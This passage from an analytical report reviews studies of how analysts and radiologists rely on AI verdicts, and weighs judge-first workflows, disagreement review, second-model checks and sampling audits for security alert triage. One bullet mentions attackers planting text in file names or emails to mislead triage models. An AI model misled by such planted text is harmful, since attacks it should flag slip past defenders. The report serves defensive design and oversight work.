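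Short experiments can't show whether people keep making a real effort under these conditions. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average and the one on AI-written plans about an hour. Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, and cite a finding that officials depart from its ratings only 3.2% of the time. In their own first experiment, only 17% of participants accepted the AI's wrong assessment. The two figures measure different things, since officials may often agree with RisCanvi because they think it is right. Still, they are a reason not to assume that people will be as sceptical in a daily job as in a three-case experiment.

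## Experiments with security tasks

A direct test of judge-first in a SOC would randomly assign some analysts to record a verdict before seeing the model's, and the rest to see the model's verdict first. None of the experiments below did this, and apparently no published security study has. Researchers have instead varied whether people had AI help, what the AI showed them, and where they thought its advice came from. The evidence for using judge-first in triage therefore still comes from other fields.

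### Two studies that come close

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a trial in which 167 external security analysts each sorted a queue of 25 emails, a fifth of them malicious. One group of 52 saw the emails in random order, with no mention of an AI. Another 59 saw them in the agent's order, with the five emails it classified as malicious at the front, but without its verdicts or reasons. The remaining 56 saw the same order with the verdicts and reasons. The last two groups differed only in whether they saw the verdicts and reasons, so comparing them isolates the effect of that information.

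The agent made two errors in the queue, flagging one harmless email and judging one malicious email harmless. The malicious email was mixed in with 19 that the agent had correctly judged benign. This mix is closer to a working queue than most experiments get, although one wrong benign verdict in 20 is still far more than the one in 293 in the invented SOC. The product normally closes emails it judges benign, but in the trial analysts reviewed them all. The trial can therefore measure whether people catch an attack that the agent calls benign, though each analyst had only one chance to do so.

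Analysts who worked without the agent's verdicts never saw them afterwards, so the trial compares having advice with not having it. A fourth group that judged each email before seeing the agent's verdict would have allowed the trial to test a judge-first workflow.

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), participants triaged alerts with four styles of explanation, and the software logged each time they changed their initial judgment after reading an explanation. The experiment compared the four styles but did not compare workflows with and without a first judgment. Its count of changed judgments also combines corrected mistakes with correct answers that participants abandoned, so a high count could be good or bad.

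### Giving up a right answer to a confident assistant

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, did separate the two kinds of change. They ran a phishing task with 34 participants and an intrusion task with 24, with a few people doing both. The intrusion participants were all studying or researching cybersecurity, but none was a professional analyst. The phishing participants came from a wider range of backgrounds, including administration and the humanities.

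Each participant in the phishing task classified three emails alone and three with a chatbot based on Llama 2. In the intrusion task, each participant classified two samples of network traffic alone and two with GPT-4. Participants could question the chatbot and revise their answers, but they did not have to commit to an answer before asking. In about half of their questions in the phishing task, participants simply asked the chatbot to classify the email.

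| Response to the assistant | Phishing (102 assisted decisions) | Intrusion (48 assisted decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong answer to match right advice | 14 | 14 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | 8 | 6 |
| Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 3 | 5 |

The assistant changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Underreliance was also more common than overreliance, but the assistant was right much more often than it was wrong, so people had more chances to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. To compare the two tendencies fairly, we'd need to know how often people followed the assistant when it was wrong.

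The intrusion results allow only a rough guess at the rate of overreliance, because the paper does not match each of the assistant's answers to a decision. About 13% of the answers were wrong, and another 31% were inconclusive. If there was one answer for each of the 48 decisions, about six were wrong. Participants gave up a right answer in five cases, so the rate of overreliance would be very high, but six errors would be too few to estimate it even if the answers were matched to decisions.

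Confident wording seems to have made people more likely to follow the chatbot's advice. In the phishing task, the chatbot gave a definite classification in 49% of its answers, and in a regression, the odds of people following these answers were about 4.8 times as high as for the others (coefficient 1.57). One participant said that the AI had changed their mind "easily". Another, in the intrusion task, noticed that the AI called a sample normal while pointing to somewhat suspicious values in it, and decided to trust their own judgment.

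Tariq and colleagues did not assign confident and hesitant wording at random. The chatbot may have used confident wording more often for easy emails, where people would have agreed with it anyway. To measure the effect of wording alone, an experiment would need the chatbot to give the same verdict on the same email in both styles.

The overall scores are also hard to interpret. In the intrusion task, recall rose from 59% without the assistant to 75% with it, so people missed fewer attacks. But everyone did the unaided samples first, so part of the gain may have come from practice. In the phishing task, the researchers randomised whether people started with or without the assistant. Recall rose from 91% to 94% with the assistant, and precision, the share of emails people called phishing that were phishing, rose from 73% to 77%.

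Tariq and colleagues suggest that participants missed fewer attacks partly because the assistant was cautious, since they had told GPT-4 to treat every sample as an intrusion until the evidence showed otherwise. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-4's own results well. Working alone, it caught only half of the intrusions and raised no false alarms, as you would expect from a classifier that flags too few samples. Participants may have gained more from its analysis of the traffic than from its verdict.

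### Whether an early mistake has a lasting effect

One analyst might rely too much on an AI and another too little on the same AI, depending on how it performs when they first use it. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had participants triage a sequence of simulated alerts. Some alerts were clearly benign or malicious and others were ambiguous or misleading. An AI recommended a priority and severity for each, with a short explanation.

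Some participants increasingly accepted the recommendations with little checking. They decided faster as the session went on and described their choices as "obvious". According to Malamas and Koutras, these participants had often seen a run of correct recommendations early. Others, who had seen misleading recommendations early, kept checking by hand and overriding the AI even after its advice improved.

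If this pattern is real, it matters for how a SOC introduces a model. Analysts could stop checking the model's work after a good first week, or spend months redoing it after one embarrassing error. But the evidence is weak. The paper reports neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests, so readers can't tell how many people the pattern describes.

The design also can't show that early errors caused the scepticism. All participants saw the same alerts in the same order, and the AI behaved the same way for each of them, so they all met the same early errors. The participants the paper describes as exposed to an early error must have differed from the others in some other way, perhaps by noticing it. A skilled or suspicious person would be more likely to notice an early error and also more likely to override the AI later, even if noticing the error had no effect on the later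 decisions.

A better experiment would randomly give half of the participants a misleading recommendation near the start and the other half the same recommendation near the end. Similarly, the mammography experiment can't show how much a good start with the AI contributed to readers' errors, because every reader had the same good start.

Malamas and Koutras also found that participants accepted assertive recommendations more readily than hedged ones. This agrees with the phishing results, but here too the wording may have varied with the difficulty of the alert.

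### Advice that carries an AI label

People may also treat advice differently just because it comes from an AI. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues tested this with 57 master's students who had varying experience of security and machine learning. Each student analysed eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Center. The researchers attributed the final recommendation in each report to either a human expert or an AI algorithm.

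Students tended to disagree with the recommendation when it carried the AI label. Knowledge of machine learning made no difference, but students with more security expertise tended to agree. This last result suggests that experts don't always resist advice, even though the veterinary radiologists rarely changed their minds.

Van Gerwen and colleagues found that the bias students perceived was statistically equivalent whether a recommendation was labelled as coming from the AI or from the human expert. They used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore. Students perceived more bias when they disagreed with a recommendation, whichever label it had. A survey that asks analysts whether the model is biased could therefore miss their reluctance to follow it, and might mostly measure how often they disagree with it.

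As with judging first, less agreement with the AI doesn't necessarily mean better calibration. The result is also consistent with the overreliance in the other studies, because an analyst can be less willing to follow an AI than a colleague and still follow it too often. The task was slower than triage, since the students read reports about threats and had no queue of alerts to clear.

### Evidence for and against, without a verdict

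If a confident verdict can lead people to abandon a right answer, one remedy is to withhold the verdict. In an approach called evaluative AI, the software presents evidence for and against each possible explanation and leaves the conclusion to the person. For a burst of failed logins, it might show that the timing fits a password attack and that the source address belongs to a company laptop with an expired password. The analyst would then have to weigh the two explanations rather than being shown one to approve.

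*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant of this kind. It selects the groups of traffic measurements, or features, such as packet counts or timing, that are most relevant to an alert. It learned to do this by imitating simulated analysts, because records of real investigations are scarce. The display also shows how strongly each feature counts for or against each possible class of traffic, using SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among its inputs.

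Thirteen people tried ContextBuddy, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each person classified four alerts in each of three conditions, choosing from six classes, two of which were harmless. One condition showed all the features, another showed only those that ContextBuddy selected, and the third let people switch between the two sets. The table gives the published percentages as numbers of people.

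| | All features | Selected features | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy attack | 11 of 13 correct | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Easy harmless alert | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Harmless alert that a classifier mistook for an attack | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Attack that a classifier mistook for harmless traffic | 11 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Overall accuracy | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
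| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |

Selecting the features raised accuracy by 21 percentage points and cut the time by 24%. The accuracy gain was statistically significant even in this small group (p = 0.008). The researchers varied the order of the first two conditions. However, seven of the 11 extra correct answers were for the harmless alert that looked like an attack, and only one was for the attack that looked harmless, the case equivalent to a wrong benign verdict.

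The results for free choice are harder to interpret because every participant did this condition last and with the same four alerts. The drop in accuracy could come from fatigue or harder alerts, or it could mean that inexperienced people do worse when they have to decide which evidence matters.

None of the three conditions showed a verdict, so the study did not test whether hiding one reduces overreliance. It shows that people with little experience work faster and more accurately with less evidence, if the software chooses that evidence well. To test the effect of hiding the verdict, the researchers would need another group who saw the same selected features plus the model's verdict.

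Analysts may be able to infer the model's verdict even when it is hidden. A display in which most features count towards "brute force" comes close to stating the verdict. In discussions after the study, participants described the free-choice condition as offering two versions of ContextBuddy. When the evidence in the two versions differed, some participants followed ContextBuddy, apparently treating the evidence as advice.

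The design is still worth a proper trial because it might save time. It also fits the way one team already divides the work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that gathers evidence and drafts reports but leaves the decision to the working analysts who voluntarily use it. However, the times in the table can't predict a SOC's workload, because participants had all the evidence on one screen, whereas analysts often have to collect it from several systems.

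### A simulation of how analysts use confidence scores

A less drastic remedy is to keep the model's confidence score and tell the analyst how to act on it. A 20% chance of an attack is usually worth investigating, even though the score may look low enough to close the alert. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) derive a cut-off score by weighing the harm of a missed attack against that of a false alarm.

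Suppose an alert has a probability *p* of being an attack. Closing it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed attack. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Escalating is cheaper when *p* is above this threshold:

Threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Chowdhury and Tanvir compared this rule with two others on a public set of labelled network traffic, using two standard machine-learning models.

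| Rule for escalating an alert | Logistic regression: missed attacks / false alarms | Random forest: missed attacks / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 50% | 23,693 / 12,959 | 27,400 / 12,034 |
| Score of at least 70% ("misaligned trust") | 32,490 / 9,285 | 27,509 / 7,681 |
| Adjusted score of at least about 9% ("aligned trust") | 2,286 / 20,396 | 77 / 18,007 |

The paper presents these as results for three interfaces, but each "analyst" is a fixed rule rather than a person. The misaligned interface does badly because the simulation assumes that people who see raw confidence scores escalate only when the score is above 70%. The simulation shows that a lower threshold catches more attacks and raises more false alarms, which would be true of almost any classifier, but it doesn't test how a confidence display affects an analyst.

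The aligned rule also uses calibrated scores, which are adjusted to match real frequencies, so the simulation can't separate the benefit of calibration from that of the lower threshold. As a safety measure, the rule escalates the most uncertain alerts, those with scores between 45% and 55%, even when they fall below the threshold. This has no effect here because the 9% threshold already escalates all of them.

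The formula is still useful for thinking about a real queue. In the invented SOC, six of the 1,760 alerts that reach analysts with a benign verdict are attacks (about 0.34%). If nothing distinguished those six from the rest, a 9% threshold would close all 1,760, including the attacks. Investigating them would be worthwhile only if a missed attack cost at least 292 times as much as a false alarm, whereas Chowdhury and Tanvir tested ratios from 5 to 20.

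A human study, designed but left for future work, would recruit 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners. Each would triage the same alerts with a plain label, with raw confidence scores, and with adjusted scores plus a recommendation. The study would show whether real people behave like the simulated ones, but it would not vary whether participants judge an alert before or after seeing the model's output.

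### Few professionals, short sessions and too many attacks

The phishing trial is the only one of these experiments whose participants were clearly security analysts. The others mainly used students, researchers and people with some technical knowledge, who may rely on an AI because they don't know what an attack looks like. Professionals know more and so are better able to challenge a verdict, but they also have more work waiting and have seen more alerts turn out to be harmless. It isn't obvious which of these differences would matter more.

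| Experiment | Decisions per person | Share that were attacks | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing trial | 25 | 20% | – |
| Tariq and colleagues, phishing | 6 | 50% | 30 minutes |
| Tariq and colleagues, intrusion | 4 | 50% | 60 minutes |
| Singh and colleagues | 12 | 50% | 90 to 120 minutes |
| Invented SOC | Repeated all day | 0.5% | Every shift |

When one in two or one in five alerts is an attack, participants have good reason to look for one. In *SAIBERSOC* (2020), students searched for simulated attacks among alerts from a university SOC's real traffic, and were even told in advance that there would be at least one. The researchers warned that this led students to expect to find something. Analysts working through a real queue learn to expect that they won't, so these experiments probably underestimate how readily analysts accept a wrong benign verdict.

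An experiment with attacks as rare as they are in practice would take many hours of analysts' time. At 142 seconds per alert, the fastest average in the ContextBuddy study, an analyst in the invented SOC would review benign verdicts for about 11.5 hours before finding a wrong one. Observing 100 wrong verdicts would take nearly 1,160 hours, and most two-hour sessions would contain none.

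## Disagreement review: screening studies in medicine and simulations in security

When attacks are this rare, a SOC can't have a second person recheck every alert. Disagreement review rechecks only the alerts on which the analyst and the model reach different verdicts, since one of them must be wrong. Many breast-screening programmes already work this way with two radiologists, and researchers have tested adding AI to the process.

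### From two verdicts to a review

1. The model and the analyst each record a verdict, in a judge-first or verdict-first workflow.
2. Software compares the two verdicts.
3. A rule selects the alerts that go to a reviewer.
4. The reviewer examines each of these alerts and closes or escalates it.

Teams can choose a wider or narrower rule for which cases go to disagreement review, which screening programmes call arbitration. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes two London screening centres with different rules. One reviews only disagreements, while the other also reviews scans that both readers found suspicious. Neither reviews scans that both readers cleared. A SOC could use a narrower rule and review only alerts that the model labelled malicious and the analyst judged benign, since an analyst's malicious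 verdict leads to an investigation anyway.

The team also decides what the reviewer sees. The reviewer might see both verdicts with names and reasons, both verdicts without names, or just the alert and its evidence.

### About 13 attacks in 290 disagreements

Suppose an analyst in the invented SOC judges the 2,000 alerts independently of the model, catches 80% of the attacks and clears 95% of the harmless alerts. The table gives the expected numbers.

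| Alerts | Analyst and model differ | Both say benign | Both say malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 attacks that the model called benign | 4.8 | 1.2 | – |
| 40 attacks that the model called malicious | 8 | – | 32 |
| 1,754 harmless alerts that the model called benign | 87.7 | 1,666.3 | – |
| 200 harmless alerts that the model called malicious | 190 | – | 10 |
| Total | 290.5 | 1,667.5 | 42 |

The reviewer gets about 290 alerts, 13 of which are attacks. The analyst and model both label about one attack benign, so it never reaches review. The four attacks among the auto-closed alerts don't reach review either.

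At 45 minutes each, the reviews would take about 218 hours a week, or the time of five or six more analysts. The SOC would catch just as many attacks without a reviewer if it escalated every alert that either the analyst or the model flagged as malicious, and it would miss the same one attack. The reviewer would have a chance to clear the 278 harmless alerts in the queue before they reach incident responders.

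Now suppose the analyst sees the model's verdict first and, like participants in several of the earlier experiments, tends to follow it. If the analyst catches only 30% of the six attacks that the model labeled benign, about two go to review and four don't. Missed attacks rise from one to four, but the review queue shrinks by only three alerts, so the team can't tell from its size that anything is wrong. This calculation leaves the analyst's other decisions unchanged, though in practice seeing the verdict might also stop the analyst from dismissing some of the 40 attacks that the model caught.

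We can write the dependence on the analyst's independence as a formula:

Share of attacks that both miss = model's miss rate × analyst's miss rate on the attacks that the model missed

The model misses 6 of the 46 attacks that reach analysts, or 13%. Multiplying by 20% for the independent analyst gives 2.6% of the attacks, and multiplying by 70% for the influenced analyst gives 9.1%. The analyst's skill on the other 40 attacks doesn't enter the formula. An analyst with an excellent overall record can still be a poor check on the model if they make the same mistakes.

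### Radiologists who get a prompt to look again

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of a one-way version of this design in routine care. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each scan independently, and if either found it suspicious, a group of radiologists discussed whether to call the woman back for more tests. For 260,739 of the women, at least one radiologist used AI software from the company Vara.

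The software has a "safety net" for the scans it rates most suspicious. It warns the radiologist only after they have read such a scan as normal. It then marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these prompts and changed their reading in response to 1,077. The sites called back 541 of the women and diagnosed 204 cancers, about one for every 11 prompts. According to the paper, radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. However, most of these scans also had a second reader, who might have flagged some of them without a prompt.

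It's too early to say how many of the 1,156 rejected prompts were also right. Any cancers they flagged may be found only during the next two or three years of follow-up.

The programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, after statistical adjustment, and called back slightly fewer women. But the study was not randomised. Radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the software, and some used it for easy scans and switched to another program for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. Vara's staff also took part in the study.

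The radiologists' first readings weren't fully independent of the AI either. The software tagged more than half of the scans as "normal" in the worklist, where radiologists could see the tag before reading the scan. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged scan and 30 seconds on a scan with no AI prediction.

The tag resembles a benign verdict on an alert. The raw counts are weak evidence that the tag made radiologists less careful. Among scans that the AI classified as normal, they found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 with the software (20 cancers) and 2.3 per 10,000 without it (25 cancers). These numbers are small, though, and radiologists may have switched programs when they suspected a cancer.

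A SOC could copy the safety net with few extra resources, because the same person takes the second look. In the invented SOC, it would prompt the analyst on 198 alerts that the model called malicious and the analyst called benign. Eight of these, or about one in 25, would be attacks, so the prompts would be right less often than the German ones. The safety net would not help catch attacks that the model called benign.

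### AI as a second or third reader

Warren and colleagues tested replacing one of two human readers with AI. Using old scans of 50,000 women from the two London centres, they compared the original pair of readers with the original first reader plus an AI system from Google, whose staff were among the researchers. Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases across the two arms. Their decisions did not affect any patient's care, but the researchers knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer within 39 months of the scan.

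*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) followed 15,356 women in live screening in Germany. Two radiologists still read every scan, and an AI system called Transpara acted as an additional reader. The radiologists couldn't see the AI's result while reading, but they could when they met to discuss the flagged scans.

The table gives rates per 1,000 women, with the comparison group of two human readers in brackets. The figures for Eisemann and colleagues are adjusted.

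| Study | Role of the AI | Cancers found | Women called back | Cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisemann and colleagues | Prompts a radiologist who has cleared a suspicious scan | 6.7 (5.7) | 37 (38) | 113 (111) |
| Warren and colleagues | Replaces the second reader | 7.8 (7.6) | 39 (42) | 116 (76) |
| Lehnen and colleagues | Acts as a third reader | 7.5 (6.8) | 55 (45) | 147 (91) |

Warren and colleagues' study was the only one in which the difference in cancers found was not statistically significant. The AI did reduce workload by halving the number of human readings, although arbitrations rose by 53% overall and more than doubled at the centre that reviewed only disagreements. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by about 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Under the same assumption, the published counts give a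 saving closer to a third. They also note that the AI could not read about 9% of the scans, which would still need two human readers.

A SOC shouldn't expect this saving. Screening programmes start with two people per scan, so replacing one with AI frees up time for the arbitrations. Most alerts get one analyst at most, so any review adds to the workload.

In Lehnen and colleagues' study, the third reader added reviews without removing any readings. This led to 861 more discussions and 149 more women called back, and found ten more cancers, or one per 86 extra discussions. The invented SOC would carry out about 23 reviews per attack, but the model had already caught most of those attacks and the analyst had dismissed them. For attacks that the model called benign, the SOC would carry out about 60 reviews each.

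The workload of disagreement review depends on how a programme sets it up. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports on GEMINI, a British study whose main workflow found 10.4% more cancers without calling back more women. It also estimates that this workflow could cut the workload by up to 31%.

### When reviewers overrule a correct AI

Most of the AI's advantage in Warren and colleagues' study disappeared after arbitration. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI flagged 65.4% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within 39 months, while the two human readers flagged 55.7%. After arbitration, the figures were 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers.

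The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. In 80 of these cases, the original screening had also missed the cancer, which was found only through later symptoms or at the next screening three years later. A second opinion is most useful in these cases, because the people who first read the scan saw nothing wrong. But the arbiters also had good reason to be sceptical, because the AI had wrongly flagged 3,124 healthy women. The arbiters correctly overruled it on 2,307 of them (74%).

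The AI's markings help explain some of the 93 mistakes. Experts had marked the true location of the cancer in 84 of the cases. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of these, both the cancer and harmless areas in 20, and only the cancer in 24. A triage model can similarly be right for the wrong reason. It might flag a login as malicious because it came from an unfamiliar address, when the real warning sign is a new rule forwarding the user's mail to a stranger. A reviewer who checks only the address will find that it belongs to a hotel and close the alert.

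Earlier scans, which the AI did not use, may also have misled the arbiters. About three-quarters of the 93 women had them on file, compared with about half of the women in the AI arm whose scans went to arbitration. Warren and colleagues suggest that arbiters may have seen no change since the last scan and concluded that nothing was wrong. In a SOC, a long history of harmless alerts from the same account could mislead analysts in the same way.

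Reviewers in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study with AI as a third reader, seem to have taken the AI's opinion less seriously than a colleague's. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they called back 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged and 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Of the women called back, 22% of the AI-only group had cancer, compared with 3.4% of the single-radiologist group. Multiplying these figures gives about ten cancers found per 1,000 AI-only flags and five per 1,000 flags from a lone radiologist, even though reviewers acted on the AI's flags a third as often.

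This looks like underreliance. To confirm it, the researchers need to know how many of the women whose flags reviewers dismissed later turned out to have cancer. AuntMinnie reported that this analysis had to wait until follow-up ended.

Reviewers who settle disagreements between people also make mistakes. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* reports on arbiters in Danish screening. Among the women whose cases they reviewed, the arbiters called back 91.2% of those with cancer and cleared 52.5% of those without it. A reviewer with the same accuracy in the invented SOC would close about one of the 13 attacks and escalate 132 of the 278 harmless alerts.

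The loss could well be larger. In the AI arm of Warren and colleagues' study, arbitrators dismissed about a quarter of the cancers that the first reader or the AI had flagged. At that rate, the SOC's reviewer would close three attacks as harmless, more than the number that the analyst and the model both missed. The reviewer would also see a similar mix of cases, since about 96% of the SOC's disagreements are harmless and 93% of the London arbitrations concerned women without cancer.

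### Errors that both judges make

The calculation for the invented SOC assumed that an analyst who judges first makes mistakes independently of the model. But some attacks are hard for both to detect. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password during office hours, from the expected city, leaves little evidence for either to find.

Breast screening allows a rough check of the assumption. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, evaluated the same Google system with the same length of follow-up. The AI detected 54.1% of the cancers and the first human reader detected 43.7%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 26% of the cancers (45.9% × 56.3%). In Warren and colleagues' sample, both missed about 35%. The samples differ, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but we would expect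 such a gap if some cancers are barely visible to either.

These readers had not seen the AI's opinion, so its influence can't explain the overlap. People in the face-matching experiment also made some of the same mistakes as the AI in their unaided first answers. Judging first removes the influence of the model's verdict, but it doesn't make a difficult alert easier. If the independent analyst caught only half, instead of 80%, of the six attacks that the model called benign, three would never reach review.

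Disagreement review works best when the two judges have different weaknesses. Lehnen and colleagues found some evidence of this. The AI detected ten cancers that the radiologists missed, and the nine invasive ones were all of a relatively low-risk type. The radiologists detected 13 that the AI missed, including four triple-negative cancers, which are an aggressive type.

But their study can't show how many cancers all three readers missed, because its count of 115 includes only cancers that at least one reader flagged. That is also why the combination of two radiologists and AI has a detection rate of 100%. A SOC's incident records have the same defect, since they contain only the attacks that someone or something noticed. Comparing the model's and analysts' errors in those records will therefore make the errors look more independent than they are.

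### Whether the reviewer should know which verdict is the AI's

Reviewers may discount a verdict if they know it came from an AI, but knowing the source helped in the experiment that provides the best evidence on whether to hide it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review scans that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. The researchers randomised both the kind of first reader and whether the radiologists knew which it was.

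The radiologists corrected a mistake by the first reader in 19.1% of readings when they knew whether that reader was an AI or a human, and in 13.6% when they didn't. These appear to be percentages of all readings, including those with nothing to correct. The abstract attributes the increase to knowing that the first reader was an AI, but the results report it for knowing the reader's identity in either case. When first readings were matched on whether they were correct, the radiologists' odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI rather than a human, mainly because they removed the AI's false alarms.

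This experiment only partly resembles disagreement review, because the radiologists saw one opinion, while a reviewer has to settle a conflict between two. The set of 220 women also included 95 cancers, a far higher share than in ordinary screening, which can change how radiologists read scans. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists flagged 59% of scans in a test set with many cancers, while the original screening radiologists had flagged 34% of the same scans. One of Sossavi's co-authors worked for the company that makes the AI.

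Knowing which judge raised a warning is useful if one judge's lone warnings are more reliable than the other's. In ScreenTrustCAD, knowing this should have made reviewers take the AI's flags more seriously, but they took them less seriously. In the invented SOC, it would hardly matter, because about 4% of the alerts that only the model called malicious are attacks, compared with 5% of those that only the independent analyst called malicious.

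A SOC could have the reviewer begin with a blind check, record a provisional verdict, and then see both earlier verdicts with their sources and reasons. The reviewer would form an opinion before learning whether it favours the model or the analyst, and could still use anything either had noticed. Warren and colleagues' arbiters looked at the scans before seeing either reader's opinion, but did not record a decision at that stage. They could always tell which opinion was the AI's, because it appeared as boxes on the images while the human reader's was on paper.

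Reviews may be hard to keep blind in a SOC. A reviewer who finds an alert in the disagreement queue knows that one judge called it malicious and the other benign, and the case notes may reveal which verdict came from the model. The software would have to hide the notes until the reviewer had recorded a verdict.

### Simulated analysts and the A2C framework

Security researchers have mostly studied how to divide alerts between people and AI, rather than what to do when the two disagree. The A2C framework, which Ndichu and colleagues trace to Chhetri and colleagues, distinguishes between automation, augmentation and collaboration. Broadly, the AI handles an alert alone, helps a person handle it, or works through it jointly with a person. Tariq and colleagues used the framework to organise a survey of the field.

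Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, propose five levels of AI autonomy, from fully manual to fully autonomous. The level depends on the task's complexity and risk. They demonstrate the idea in a simulated network with an assistant built on a language model.

Under either approach, a team could add disagreement review to the alerts that people and AI both judge. Simulations are weak evidence of whether this would help, because whoever builds one has to decide how the simulated people behave. If a simulated analyst makes errors at random, the errors will be independent of the model's and the review will look effective. In the two calculations for the invented SOC, changing the assumption about analysts' errors raises the number of missed attacks from one to four.

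Medical simulations have the same weakness. Kelly and colleagues estimated that replacing the second reader with AI would raise cancer detection by 17.7%. When real people arbitrated in Warren and colleagues' study, the increase was under 3% and not significant. By contrast, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* uses the opinions that radiologists gave at the time in place of an arbiter's decision, so if both radiologists had cleared a scan, the simulated arbiter always overrules the AI, even when the AI is right.

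Trials with working analysts would avoid this problem, but field evidence of any kind is scarce in alert screening. Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 core studies and found that only a small subset had been tried in production or in the field. None of the security experiments in the previous section sent disagreements to a reviewer.

### A second model as the other judge

A SOC could also compare the model's verdict with another model's. A second model can read all 10,000 alerts, including the 8,000 auto-closed ones.

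Suppose the second model is as accurate as the first, catching 80% of attacks and wrongly flagging 2% of harmless alerts. If its errors were independent of the first model's, it would flag about 163 of the auto-closed alerts, including three of the four attacks. Reviewing them would take a person about 122 hours at 45 minutes each. If the second model caught only 30% of the attacks that the first missed, it would flag almost as many alerts but only one attack.

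The lower figure may well be closer to the truth. Two language models may have learned from much of the same text and so share blind spots. They can also fail together for reasons that have nothing to do with training:

- If both read the same package of evidence, neither will notice a log that the first model failed to retrieve.
- If the second model reads the first one's explanation, it is in the position of a verdict-first analyst and may simply go along with it.
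- If an attacker plants text in a file name or an email to mislead the first model, the same text may mislead the second.

A team can reduce the overlap by choosing a second model from a different developer, having it gather its own evidence, and withholding the first model's verdict and reasons from it. Running the same model twice with different prompts is cheaper, but much of the disagreement may then be random variation on borderline alerts, while both runs make the same confident mistakes.

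Before relying on a second model, a team should test it on attacks that the first one labeled benign, because its overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will detect those. The first model in the invented SOC misses ten attacks a week, but the team won't know about most of them and would probably need simulated attacks to get enough cases.

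## What a random sample of auto-closed alerts can detect

A sampling audit sends a random share of the auto-closed alerts to a person rather than to a second model. Because the sample is random, the team can calculate how likely the audit is to find a missed attack, and how many missed attacks could remain if it finds none.

### The chance of finding at least one

Suppose the auditor checks a fraction *f* of the auto-closed alerts, and *m* of those alerts are missed attacks. Each missed attack has a chance of 1 − *f* of staying out of the sample. The chance that all of them stay out is about (1 − *f*)^*m*, so:

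Chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*

The exact version uses the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for the pool shrinking as the auditor draws from it. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on inspecting goods, gives the formula. With 8,000 alerts, the two versions give almost the same answer.

The invented SOC auto-closes 8,000 alerts a week, and four of them are attacks. The table assumes 45 minutes per check, as before.

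| Audit | Checks | Hours | Chance of finding at least one missed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% sample, one week | 80 | 60 | 4% |
| 5% sample, one week | 400 | 300 | 19% |
| 5% sample, twelve weeks | 4,800 | 3,600 | 91% |
| 53% sample, one week | About 4,200 | About 3,150 | 95% |

Reviewing a 5% sample takes seven or eight full-time analysts and usually finds no mistakes in a given week. It is much more likely to find one over a quarter, as long as the model's error rate stays the same.

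Even then, the audit finds very few of the missed attacks. Over twelve weeks the model closes 48 attacks, and a 5% sample contains two or three of them on average. The rest stay closed unless the team uses those to look for more. If the audit finds an attack that the model dismissed because the login came from a familiar address, the team can search all its closed alerts for the same pattern. That search may well find more attacks than the sample did.

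Attacks that trigger several alerts are easier to find. If one intrusion sets off ten alerts and the model closes them all, a 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one.

The audit is much less likely to find an attack when attacks are rarer. At the 0.01% rate that Ndichu and colleagues cited, the invented SOC would auto-close only about four attacks a year. A 5% sample over the whole year would have a 19% chance of finding at least one of them.

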